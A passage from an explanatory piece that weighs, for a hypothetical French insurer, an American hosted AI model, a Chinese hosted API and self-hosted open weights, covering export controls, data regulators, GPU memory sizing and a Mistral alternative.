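The American model has the worst record on access, since foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 on the evening of the June order. The Chinese government has not proposed licensing ordinary API access, but a developer in China also has to obey the government's other orders. If the insurer used a Chinese API, it would be sending medical and financial records to a Chinese company, and a French regulator could object, as Italy's did with DeepSeek. Putting that company on the Entity List wouldn't by itself stop the insurer from using the API,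 but the insurer would have to keep unpublished American software or technology out of its prompts.

Neither government can remotely switch off the copy in Lyon, but the insurer has to provide the hardware and staff to run it. At four bits per parameter, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters takes up 1.2 terabytes. Two servers with eight H100s each have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, which leaves little room for the claims, so the insurer would probably want three. A smaller model would fit on one server and may read claims just as well.

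If the American model is clearly better at the work, the insurer can use it every day and keep the Chinese weights as a backup, testing them regularly on real claims. The Chinese hosted model is the hardest of the three to justify. It is cheap to start with, but both governments can interfere with it, and the insurer can often get the same model's weights for free.

The insurer should also test an open model from Mistral, a French company. According to National Law Review, Mistral is the only developer outside the United States and China that observers consistently describe as near the frontier. If Mistral's model reads the claims well enough, the insurer gets the protection of running the weights itself without worrying about the next Chinese release, though it would still need American chips.
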